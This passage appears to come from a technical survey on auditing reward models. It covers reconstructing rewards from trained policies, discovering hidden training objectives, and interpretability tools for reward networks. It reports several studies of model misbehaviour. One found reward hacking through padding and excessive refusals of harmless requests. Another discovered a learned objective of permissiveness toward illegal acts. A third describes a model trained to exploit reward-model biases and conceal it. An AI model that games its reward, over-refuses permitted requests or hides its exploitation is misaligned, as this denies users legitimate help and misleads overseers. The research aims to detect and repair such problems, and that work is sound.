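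This equals σ(2), so a network that predicts this probability correctly must score B two points higher than A, the original difference in reward. Z(x) cancels out, so there is no need to compute it. With only one response from the original model, the method is the same as Bradley-Terry training on pairs in which the trained model's response is always the preferred one.

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B against five known reward models. For each one, they reconstructed a reward from about 50,000 contrasts and compared it with the real reward. They also trained a new policy on the reconstruction and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original trained policy. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that neither policy was better.

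| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Overlap of top 10% | Win rate of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

Only one of the five reward models in *IR³* reached a correlation of 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives that figure as the minimum for all of them. The results are still good. The overlap among the highest-scoring responses matters most for reward hacking, because training moves the policy toward those responses.

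Simpler methods can also copy the trained policy. In one comparison, the average true reward was 2.15 before training and 4.55 after. A policy trained on IR³'s reconstructed reward reached 4.41, recovering 94 per cent of the gain. Plain imitation of the trained model's answers reached 3.78, and DPO, with those answers as the preferred ones, reached 4.52. But unlike DPO, IR³ produces a separate reward network that researchers can analyse.

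A reward reconstructed this way describes only what training changed. If the original model already favoured "freedom" over "love" and training did not change that, the preference remains in π₀ and does not appear in the reward. To learn everything a model favours, an auditor also has to study the original model.

### Detecting and repairing reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into contributions from separate features. They then collect responses that people already know to be hacked, meaning that they score well for bad reasons. For each feature, they calculate

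H = (average contribution on hacked responses − usual average) / usual standard deviation.

A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the reward of hacked responses and its H is above 2. For example, a feature for restating the question might normally add 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If it adds 0.7 on hacked responses, its H is 3 and the method flags it. A feature for relevance that adds 1.5 points everywhere has an H of 0, so it is not flagged.

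They tested this on a synthetic over-optimisation task, on excessive length and on excessive refusals. The total contribution of the flagged features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, while the training reward model's score had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.72. Simple rules written for each problem did well only for length, with an AUC of 0.79. The 22 features flagged for excessive length included padding, restatement and unnecessary caveats.

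The most direct repair is to retrain the policy on the reward without the flagged features. A stronger version, which also subtracts a penalty for those features, reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. The best competing method, InfoRM, left refusals of harmless requests at 14.5 per cent. Another option, which takes less compute, samples 16 answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest corrected reward. This reduced refusals of harmless requests to 11.5 per cent.

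The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the problem looks like. The tests mainly measured the problem being fixed and general ability. Lamparth and colleagues' work on length penalties is a reason to check whether the retrained policy has picked up another bias instead.

### Finding objectives in training checkpoints

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduced Obj-Disco, a method that looks for objectives nobody has listed in advance. It requires much more access than IR³ because it uses both the reward signal and checkpoints, the copies of the policy that developers save during training. It is therefore a tool for developers, or for auditors who have their cooperation.

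The method builds up a list of objectives, each a short phrase such as "increase response length and verbosity", in repeated rounds:

1. It samples 100 prompts, has every checkpoint answer them, and keeps the 25 prompts on which the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. A proposer model, normally GPT-4o-mini, reads the successive checkpoints' answers in small batches and suggests objectives that would explain how they change. It also sees the objectives already on the list, so that it looks for something new.
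3. A judge model scores the responses on each candidate. The method fits a weighted sum of objectives to the reward and selects the candidate that reduces the error most.
4. The selected objective has to pass two checks. Other judge models must give similar scores when they read its description, and its average score must follow a simple curve over the course of training, such as a straight line or a rise that levels off. If it fails either check, the method drops it and starts another round.

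The error measure is

Obj-Error = √(average of (R(x, y) − C(x, y))²),

where R is the real reward, C is the prediction from the objectives, and the average covers responses from all checkpoints. If R and C run from 0 to 1, missing every response by 0.1 gives an error of 0.1. So does missing one response in nine by 0.3 and predicting the rest perfectly. Large misses count heavily because they may point to an objective that the list lacks. Chen and colleagues fit the weights on earlier checkpoints and test them on the last one.

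Chen and colleagues' main result is that the discovered objectives capture more than 90 per cent of reward behaviour. To obtain this figure, they trained a new policy on the discovered objectives and divided the real reward it earned by the real reward the original trained policy earned. The figure doesn't measure how much of the variation in the reward the objectives explain. Obj-Disco consistently passed 90 per cent, both when the real reward was a known mixture of three objectives and when it came from open reward models. Asking the proposer for a complete list in one step sometimes came close, but the results varied more.

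The ratio overstates success because it counts reward that the model earned before any training. By this measure, the untrained model in the IR³ comparison would score 47 per cent and the imitation policy 83 per cent, although the imitation policy achieved only 68 per cent of the gain. The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which is arbitrary for a Bradley-Terry reward model.

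Human judgements give more modest support. In one study, 16 people saw an answer from the original trained policy and chose the most similar of four other answers. They chose the one from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 per cent of the time, the one from the policy trained on the one-step list 27.1 per cent, the untrained model's 20.6 per cent and the one from a third method's policy 16.7 per cent. In another study, 20 people read example answers from successive checkpoints and tried to pick the matching objective from four descriptions. They were right only 39.9 per cent of the time with examples selected by Obj-Disco and 25.5 per cent with random examples, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

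### A hidden incentive to discuss illegal acts

Chen and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against a reward model for helpfulness, using prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In one run, Obj-Disco found three objectives: give specific practical advice (weight 0.35), write longer answers (0.27), and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). The third is a plausible result of rewarding only helpfulness on prompts that often ask for something harmful. The researchers read answers from the final model to confirm that the problem was real.

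Obj-Disco found at least one misaligned objective in 58.8 per cent of 34 runs, while the one-step list never found any. A version that chose from 15 objectives prepared in advance found one in 44.1 per cent of runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing prompts at random instead of by their error lowered Obj-Disco's rate to 32.4 per cent, which suggests that concentrating on unexplained reward helps.

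A single run therefore misses the problem about four times in ten, and runs can also suggest different objectives. Another run listed "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities" together with an increase in prejudiced language. Anyone using the method should repeat it and check the suggestions against actual answers.

The researchers then tried to repair the problem by replacing a discovered objective about describing illegal activities with one about avoiding harmful advice, and retraining the policy. In ten new runs, they found no misaligned objective. If the problem had remained as easy to detect as before, the probability of ten misses in a row would have been about 1 in 7,000. But they used the same tool to choose the repair and to check whether it worked, so a separate safety test would be stronger evidence.

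### Estimating uncertainty about the reward

IR³ and Obj-Disco each return a single answer, even when other rewards would fit almost as well. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models. They assume the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the response y, and θ contains the unknown weights. They start with a bell curve centred on zero for each weight and update it using pairs of responses from before and after training. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each pair.

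The distribution can distinguish two reasons for an uncertain prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that response A is better than B is 50 per cent. Every plausible reward might give 50 per cent, in which case the responses are simply close. Or half of the plausible rewards might give 90 per cent and the other half 10 per cent, in which case we don't know which reward is right. The method separates the two cases with

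total uncertainty = average uncertainty under each reward + disagreement between rewards.

The total entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Disagreement accounts for none of it in the first case and about 0.53 bits in the second. High disagreement is a reason for an auditor not to rely on the inferred reward for that response.

Bou and colleagues tested the method on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters that they had trained to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They divided the pairs into five rounds, and the distribution narrowed with each round. This narrowing is weaker evidence than it seems, because extra comparisons narrow the distribution in a model of this form even if its assumptions are wrong. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance from the training data. Much of this correlation also follows from the mathematics,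 since the variance of a weighted sum grows as the numbers in φ(y) move away from their average.

A more convincing test was to train new policies on the inferred rewards. The policy trained on the first round's reward hacked it, avoiding toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did, and the text stayed fluent. The method did less well on helpfulness, where the inferred reward ordered about 73 per cent of pairs correctly. A weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple to capture qualities like helpfulness.

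### How DPO's implicit reward generalises

The implicit reward of a model trained with DPO is one candidate for its training objective. If DPO taught the model what people prefer, this reward should rank new responses correctly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by comparing implicit rewards with ordinary reward models trained on the same preference pairs, using base models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset. On data from other sources, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in more than 90 per cent of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at worst.

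Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The ordinary reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the ordinary reward model still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

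This happens because training changes the two rewards differently. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal state, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings, so what it learns about one wording carries over to others. The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token. Making "Yes" more likely as the first word makes other first words less likely, including "Certainly". Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer.

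The effect was smaller with realistic data. The table shows average accuracy for six base models after training on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences.

| Test responses | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't know why. But they rule out one popular explanation for its weaknesses, which is that it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. When the task was to find a route through a graph that visits every point once, the implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3 per cent of the time, even though the same model couldn't write any.

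Despite these errors, the implicit reward describes the model correctly, because it is by definition a reward for which the trained policy is optimal. In the experiment on agreement, the model had learned to favour particular wordings, although the training pairs could equally have taught it to favour agreement. An auditor who checked only the original responses would have inferred the wrong objective, even though it fit all of those responses.

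### What a good fit can establish

An inferred reward that predicts new responses well is a useful summary of how training changed the model on similar prompts. Training a new policy on it is a harder test, because training will push the policy towards some responses that the inferred reward scores wrongly. But even if the new policy matches the original, the inferred reward may still differ from the one used to train the original.

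Suppose the earlier example has a third possible response, with an original probability of one in a million. Two reward functions differ only in how they score this response, with the first giving it 0 and the second giving it 10. With β = 1, the optimal policies are almost identical. The rare response appears about 1 per cent of the time under the second reward and almost never under the first, so a modest sample could easily miss the difference. With β = 0.5, the second policy produces the rare response about 98 per cent of the time, while the first still almost never does. A reward function that fits the behaviour of a lightly trained model can therefore fail badly when someone optimises it harder.

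The tests with known rewards are also easier than a real audit. The researchers knew that training had used a single reward, and they had the model from just before that training began. Commercial models often go through several stages of training with different rewards, and a method that compares the first model with the last will combine those rewards into one function. That function may predict the final model's answers without matching any reward the developers used.

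The reward used in training may differ from what the trained model pursues. A model that aims for accuracy and one that aims for an accuracy grader's approval could give the same answers on every audited prompt, and an auditor would then infer the same reward for both. Telling them apart requires prompts on which the two aims lead to different answers, or evidence from inside the network.

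## Looking inside the reward model's network

With a reward model's weights, researchers can study how the network computes a score as well as which responses score highly. This is in some ways easier than studying an ordinary language model, because a reward model outputs a single number, calculated in the last step as a weighted sum, rather than a probability for each of perhaps 128,000 tokens. Preference pairs also provide ready-made comparisons.

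### Splitting a score by layer

Most reward models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer passes a long list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to the list. Let h be the final state of the list at the last token, w the reward head's weights and b a constant. Then

r = w·h + b, with h = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L,

where e is the starting state and u₁ to u_L are the outputs of the L layers. Multiplying out gives

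r = w·e + w·u₁ + w·u₂ + … + w·u_L + b.

Each term is one layer's direct contribution to the score. Researchers call this calculation projecting the layer's output onto w, because only the part of the output that lies along w contributes directly to the score.

Suppose the list has just two numbers, w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A network with two layers might score two responses like this:

| Step | Added for A | Contribution | Added for B | Contribution | Gap so far |
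|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 2 | (0.5, −1) | 2.0 | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Final state | (2, 0) | 4.0 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Response A wins by 3 points, and layer 2 contributes 2.5 of them. The last column comes from applying the reward head after each step. Real networks also rescale the final state before the reward head, so the contributions add up to the score only after correcting for the rescaling.

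*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for these calculations and tests it on two open reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. One is a Skywork model with an ordinary reward head. The other is ArmoRM, which combines 19 ratings using weights that depend on the prompt. The test used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench covering helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity.

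In the Skywork model, the score gap between the two responses reached half its final size about 90 per cent of the way through the network for every kind of pair. In ArmoRM, this happened 64 to 78 per cent of the way through on average and varied much more from pair to pair. By default, the library replaces ArmoRM's changing weights with a plain average of the 19 ratings, so its results for that model apply to an approximation of the score.

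Early layers may still matter when the gap appears late. An early layer might detect a harmful request and record it in a direction orthogonal to w, and a later layer might then use that record to lower the score.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs on helpfulness, safety and correctness. The Skywork model relied on almost the same components for every kind of pair, with any two top-ten lists sharing at least nine entries. In ArmoRM, any two lists shared six to eight.

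### Contribution and cause

A layer's direct contribution leaves out its effects through later layers. Activation patching includes them. The researcher runs the network on the preferred response, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected response, and measures how much the score changes. In the example above, suppose layer 2's output depends only on layer 1's output. Replacing layer 1's output for response A with its output for response B would then remove the whole 3-point gap, although layer 1 directly contributes only 0.5 points of it.

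Nadaf patched all 64 components in each model, using one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and used rank correlations to compare the size of the effects with the size of the direct contributions. The correlations would be close to 1 if direct contributions were a good guide to causes.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
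| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP made the largest direct contribution, 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, although its direct contribution was unremarkable.

Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since other parts of the network can compensate for a change in a late MLP but not for one in the first layers. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because only the rescaling step and the reward head come after it. Patching that MLP should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses' scores. The result might be due to the rescaling or to the way the experiment lined up responses of different lengths.

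The effect of 30.31 points is also suspiciously large, since the average gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was 6.4. Swapping in the first MLP's output from a different text probably put the network into a state that no real text produces. In that case, the result shows the first layer is necessary but doesn't explain why one answer scored higher than the other.

The comparison covers only six combinations of model and pair, partly because patching one pair took about 30 minutes on a single processor, while calculating the contributions took 10 seconds. Six combinations are enough to show that contributions can be a poor guide to causes, but too few to show how often this happens.

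Nadaf also looked for directions in the internal state that separate contrasting responses, such as those that agree with the user and those that don't. Adding the "agreement" direction to the Skywork model's state raised the score linearly, by about 1 point per unit, the largest effect of the six concepts. This is weak evidence that the model rewards agreement, because for all six concepts the effect was about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w, which the arithmetic of a weighted sum would produce by itself. The directions for confidence and hedging also both raised the score, although they should be near opposites, so they probably share some other property. In two short test pairs, the same model strongly preferred the non-sycophantic answer.

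### Sparse features in a preference model

A researcher can know that the last MLP contributes 5.60 points without knowing which property of the response caused it. Sparse autoencoders split the network's activations into smaller units, called features, that people can try to name. The reward-lens library can split a score by these features, but Nadaf lists that experiment as future work.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, had already tried a version of this method on an older reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on each of six layers. Using the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps, they picked the 300 features that seemed to matter most according to a quick approximation, then removed these one at a time to measure their actual effect.

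Many of the features were crude. Removing a feature that responded to "I don't know" raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. "I don't know" scored lower as an answer to a factual question than an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Made-up web addresses also scored lower than the Paris statement. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling users they were right and the assistant had been wrong.

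The experiment is causal, since Riggs and Brinkmann changed the network and measured the result. But removing the features rarely eliminated the full difference in score. For web addresses, some difference remained even after they removed the five most important features. Other features may account for the rest, or the autoencoder may have missed it. The autoencoders for later layers, which are closest to the score, were also harder to interpret and less accurate. A commenter asked whether people could find the same biases by reading high-scoring answers, but the post doesn't compare the two methods.

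Feature labels are another weak point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. This matters for reward models because a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of text, and nobody has tested the labels on them.

Some early work looked for traces of feedback in the policy instead. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used the term "learned feedback patterns" for patterns in a policy's internal states that form during RLHF and improve its performance on the training task. They trained simple predictors on sparse features of these states to estimate the feedback a text would have received, and compared the estimates with the true feedback. More recent work, such as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025),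 builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model.

### Information a reward model holds but may not use

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as harmfulness, from a network's internal state while the network stays fixed. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark built from probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe is trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels per property and a hard version with three.

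The reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6 per cent on the easy version and 67.0 per cent on the hard one. A baseline built on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 75.2 and 62.0 per cent. Huo and colleagues describe their baselines as reward models also trained on preference data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the language model already contained before that training. No reward model did best on all six properties.

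Some of the scores may also be weak evidence about the networks. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity in the easy version. This would happen if 90.9 per cent of the test responses had the same label and the probes always predicted that label.

Even a perfect probe can't show that a property affects the score. In the earlier example, w = (2, −1), so moving the final state along the direction (1, 2) changes the score by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. If a network stored the language of a response along that direction, a probe could read it without error, but it would have no effect on the reward.

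Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, then trained a policy against each. For every property, the probe's accuracy and the policy's win rate had a correlation above 0.8. But more data or a larger base model could improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that the information the probes found made the policies better.

They also used the labelled responses to judge whether individual scores were reliable. For each property, they grouped the internal states into clusters and found the centre of each. If a new response's state was far from every centre, they treated its score as unreliable and left the response out of training. The resulting policy won 62.5 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, against 57.3 per cent for ordinary training and 54.3 per cent when they dropped the same number of responses at random.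 Distance from familiar examples therefore seems useful for spotting unreliable scores. Huo and colleagues also interpret closeness to the clusters for a property, such as harmlessness, as a sign that the score relies on that property. But the distance is calculated without w, so it can't show what the score relies on. A response about pipe bombs, for example, will be close to other responses about dangerous topics whatever determines its score.

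### Removing a direction from the internal state

A better test of whether a reward model uses a property is to remove the property from the internal state and score the response again. Fein and colleagues developed this into a repair method, which they call mechanistic reward shaping. For length, they collected concise and padded correct answers to the same mathematics problems. They subtracted the average final state for the concise answers from the average for the padded ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. The corrected state is

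h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction. Because the reward head is linear, the new score is

r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p).

At α = 1, the state's component along p no longer affects the score. If p = (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example, response A falls from 4.0 to 3.52 and response B from 1.0 to 0.44. B loses more because its state has a larger component along p. Replacing w with w − α(w·p)p would give exactly the same scores, so the method is equivalent to a small edit of the reward head and requires no retraining.

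The correction reduced the length bias in both directions. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for an old OpenAssistant model that favoured long answers. For a Skywork model that had wrongly penalised long answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on the benchmark across five reward models barely changed, falling from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

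The method also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. After the correction, the reward models still gave higher scores to direct answers on questions where they had ranked the options correctly, but gave higher scores to hedged answers where they had ranked them wrongly. A third bias was that an answer's position in a list of options changed accuracy by between 2 and 28 per cent. The correction significantly reduced this effect in three of the five models.

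The right strength for the correction, α, depends on the model. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. At α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At α = 0.5, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. Developers therefore need some labelled answers to tune the correction, because one that is too strong removes useful information along with the bias.

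Sycophancy remained, because every setting that reduced agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused some other harm. This is understandable, since agreeing with a user who is right is part of giving a correct answer, and one direction can't separate the two cases. Fein and colleagues also count the preference for particular language models' writing styles among the biases that resist a simple correction.

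These tests used fixed answers or picked the best answer from a set. They didn't train a policy, so they can't rule out a side effect like the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found with a length penalty.

### Descriptions in ordinary English

Each of these methods requires somebody to choose a property in advance or name a feature afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool from Anthropic that produces a written description directly. One language model reads an internal state h and writes a description of it, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the first model with the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², which is higher when the rebuilt state ĥ is closer to h, while the second model learns to rebuild states more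 accurately.

This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and penalised large departures from that style. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the internal states, but the descriptions still contained many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that did not appear in the text. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

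One test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented academic paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder could discover that the model represented internally that it was exploiting reward model biases, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model bias. Descriptions that the natural language autoencoder produced from a later layer also mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

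Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises such practical uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts, but now prefers work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team changed focus partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had announced a year earlier.

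The model in the chocolate experiment was a policy, and nobody seems to have published work using a natural language autoencoder on a reward model. Doing so could be useful because an ordinary reward model can't write out its reasons. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether these tools can extract information that a language model can't or won't state, such as the native language of an essay's writer. Developers might not need to train a new autoencoder for each reward model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for a language model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of accuracy. It is an open question whether preference training is light enough for this to hold.

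The score depends on a single direction, w, among thousands in the final state, so a reconstruction could capture 80 per cent of the state's variation and still lose the part that determines the score. Researchers could check for this by passing the reconstructed state through the rest of the network and comparing the resulting score with the original.

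## Reward models built from readable parts

With an ordinary reward model, researchers have to work out after training what the score consists of. Developers can instead build the score from readable parts, so that people can see how each response's score adds up. A part may still not measure what its name suggests, so these designs need testing too.

### ArmoRM's ratings and gate

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM in 2024 around ratings rather than comparisons. They took a Llama 3 8B reward model already trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, froze it, and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings from the model's final internal state. The ratings, some from people and some from GPT-4, come from eight datasets and include helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and code readability.

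A second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

R(x, y) = g₁(x)·r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)·r′₁₉(x, y), with r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbosity.

Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so the formula subtracts λᵢ times the verbosity rating from each. Wang and colleagues chose every λᵢ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. The correction removes the correlation only on average, so the score can still favour long answers to some kinds of prompt. They then trained the gate on ordinary preference pairs and left everything else fixed.

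Suppose a pharmacist writing an exam and a distressed teenager both ask for the maximum dose of a painkiller. Response A gives only the number. Response B is vaguer about the number but includes warnings and suggests talking to someone. For simplicity, each response gets two ratings, which don't change with the prompt.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Score for the pharmacist (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Score for the teenager (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
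|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Only the gate's weights differ between the two cases, and they change which response wins. Response A wins whenever the weight on safety is below 0.4. A developer can see that safety had a weight of 0.7 for the teenager but can't see why, because the gate is an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers.

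### An audit of ArmoRM's labels

An informal audit posted online in 2026 tested whether ArmoRM's 19 outputs, or heads, measure the qualities they are named for. It included four analyses, the first three run on 800 preference pairs from HH-RLHF.

The first looked for overlap and found that 25 of the 171 possible pairs of heads had rank correlations stronger than 0.7. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. Increasing the weight on one head in such a pair therefore has much the same effect as increasing it on the other.

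In the second, probes predicted from the model's internal state whether a head's score was above its median, with 74 to 92 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence that the heads represent anything meaningful, because each head's score is a weighted sum of that state.

The third compared the heads' weights, which pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their similarity explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the correlations. The rest of the variation probably comes from the internal states, where qualities such as helpfulness and correctness tend to rise and fall together.

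The last analysis measured how often each head gave the preferred response the higher score. Only one head passed the 65 per cent threshold on HH-RLHF, but 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people had rated on five qualities. Heads could fail on HH-RLHF even if they accurately measured what they were meant to. For example, a head that measured verbosity perfectly would fail if annotators preferred short answers.

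A better test used HelpSteer2 pairs that differed clearly on one quality and little on the other four. The verbosity head was right 95 per cent of the time and the complexity head 86 per cent, although there were only 35 pairs for complexity. The helpfulness head was right on only 67 per cent of the helpfulness pairs, and the heads labelled safety and instruction following did slightly better on those same pairs. ArmoRM had learned these five ratings from an earlier dataset in the same series, so HelpSteer2 is a fairly easy test.

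A more serious problem is that the audit reports results for heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which is among the 19 objectives that Wang and colleagues list. At least some of the heads must therefore be mislabelled, and the audit's comparison between helpfulness and safety may not involve the safety head at all. The results for verbosity and complexity are more credible, because mislabelled heads would probably not do so well on pairs chosen to isolate those qualities.

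### Experts without labels

ArmoRM needs hundreds of thousands of ratings. A mixture-of-experts reward model learns its parts from ordinary preference pairs instead. It has a similar formula,

r(x, y) = π₁(x)·r₁(x, y) + … + π_K(x)·r_K(x, y),

where each expert r_k is a linear head and the router π sets the weights from the prompt. Nobody tells the experts what to measure, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

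Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from ArmoRM's, found in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that under ordinary training the router spread its weight almost evenly and the experts behaved much alike, which leaves little to find by inspecting them. The group added three terms to the loss. One favours concentrating each prompt on a few experts, another keeps all the experts in use, and the third penalises experts whose judgements of response pairs are correlated.

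They tested the result on Reddit discussions from four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without giving the model the category labels. For each expert, they took the 50 prompts with the highest routing weights. On average, 84.8 per cent of these belonged to the expert's main category, compared with 60.8 per cent without the extra terms. For example, a condo owner's question about noise complaints went almost entirely to the professional expert.

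The separation also made the model easier to adapt. After researchers updated the router on 50 examples of someone's preferences, accuracy on a personalisation benchmark rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same design without the extra terms.

### Contribution-Contrast

A routing weight reveals which prompts an expert handles but not what it rewards. An expert for legal questions might favour cautious advice or aggressive advice. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, propose a measure called Contribution-Contrast that includes both the weight and the judgement:

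Δc_k = π_k(x)·(r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)).

Suppose the model gives its cooking expert a weight of 0.9 and a second expert a weight of 0.1 on a cooking question. The cooking expert scores the chosen answer 0.1 points higher than the rejected one, while the second expert scores it 2 points lower. Their contributions are +0.09 and −0.20, so the second expert makes the model rank the pair wrongly, though someone who looked only at the routing weights would blame the cooking expert.

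For each expert, GPT-5 describes what the ten pairs with the expert's largest contributions, in either direction, have in common. One expert trained on Reddit data favoured "blunt, sardonic humor" over polite replies, and another favoured legal answers that cite statutes. The experts aren't always distinct, since three of the 20 on a second dataset received identical descriptions, about following output formats.

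The researchers compared three ways of choosing the example pairs from one model trained on Reddit data. This model's extra loss terms applied to contributions rather than routing weights.

| Basis for choosing the pairs | Expert and full model prefer the same response | Removing the expert changes the model's choice | Expert prefers the response people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
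| Difference in the expert's scores | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

The first column favours Contribution-Contrast partly by construction, because an expert that contributes a lot to a score difference will usually agree with the total. Agreement can also be high because the experts are nearly identical, as they were without the extra loss terms, when agreement reached 99.8 per cent. The three methods hardly differ in the middle column, which comes from an actual intervention. However, five human annotators rated the Contribution-Contrast examples as the most coherent and their descriptions as the best. The method therefore seems to produce better descriptions of the experts, but there is little evidence that it finds the pairs in which an expert is decisive.

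### Concept bottlenecks and the choice of labels

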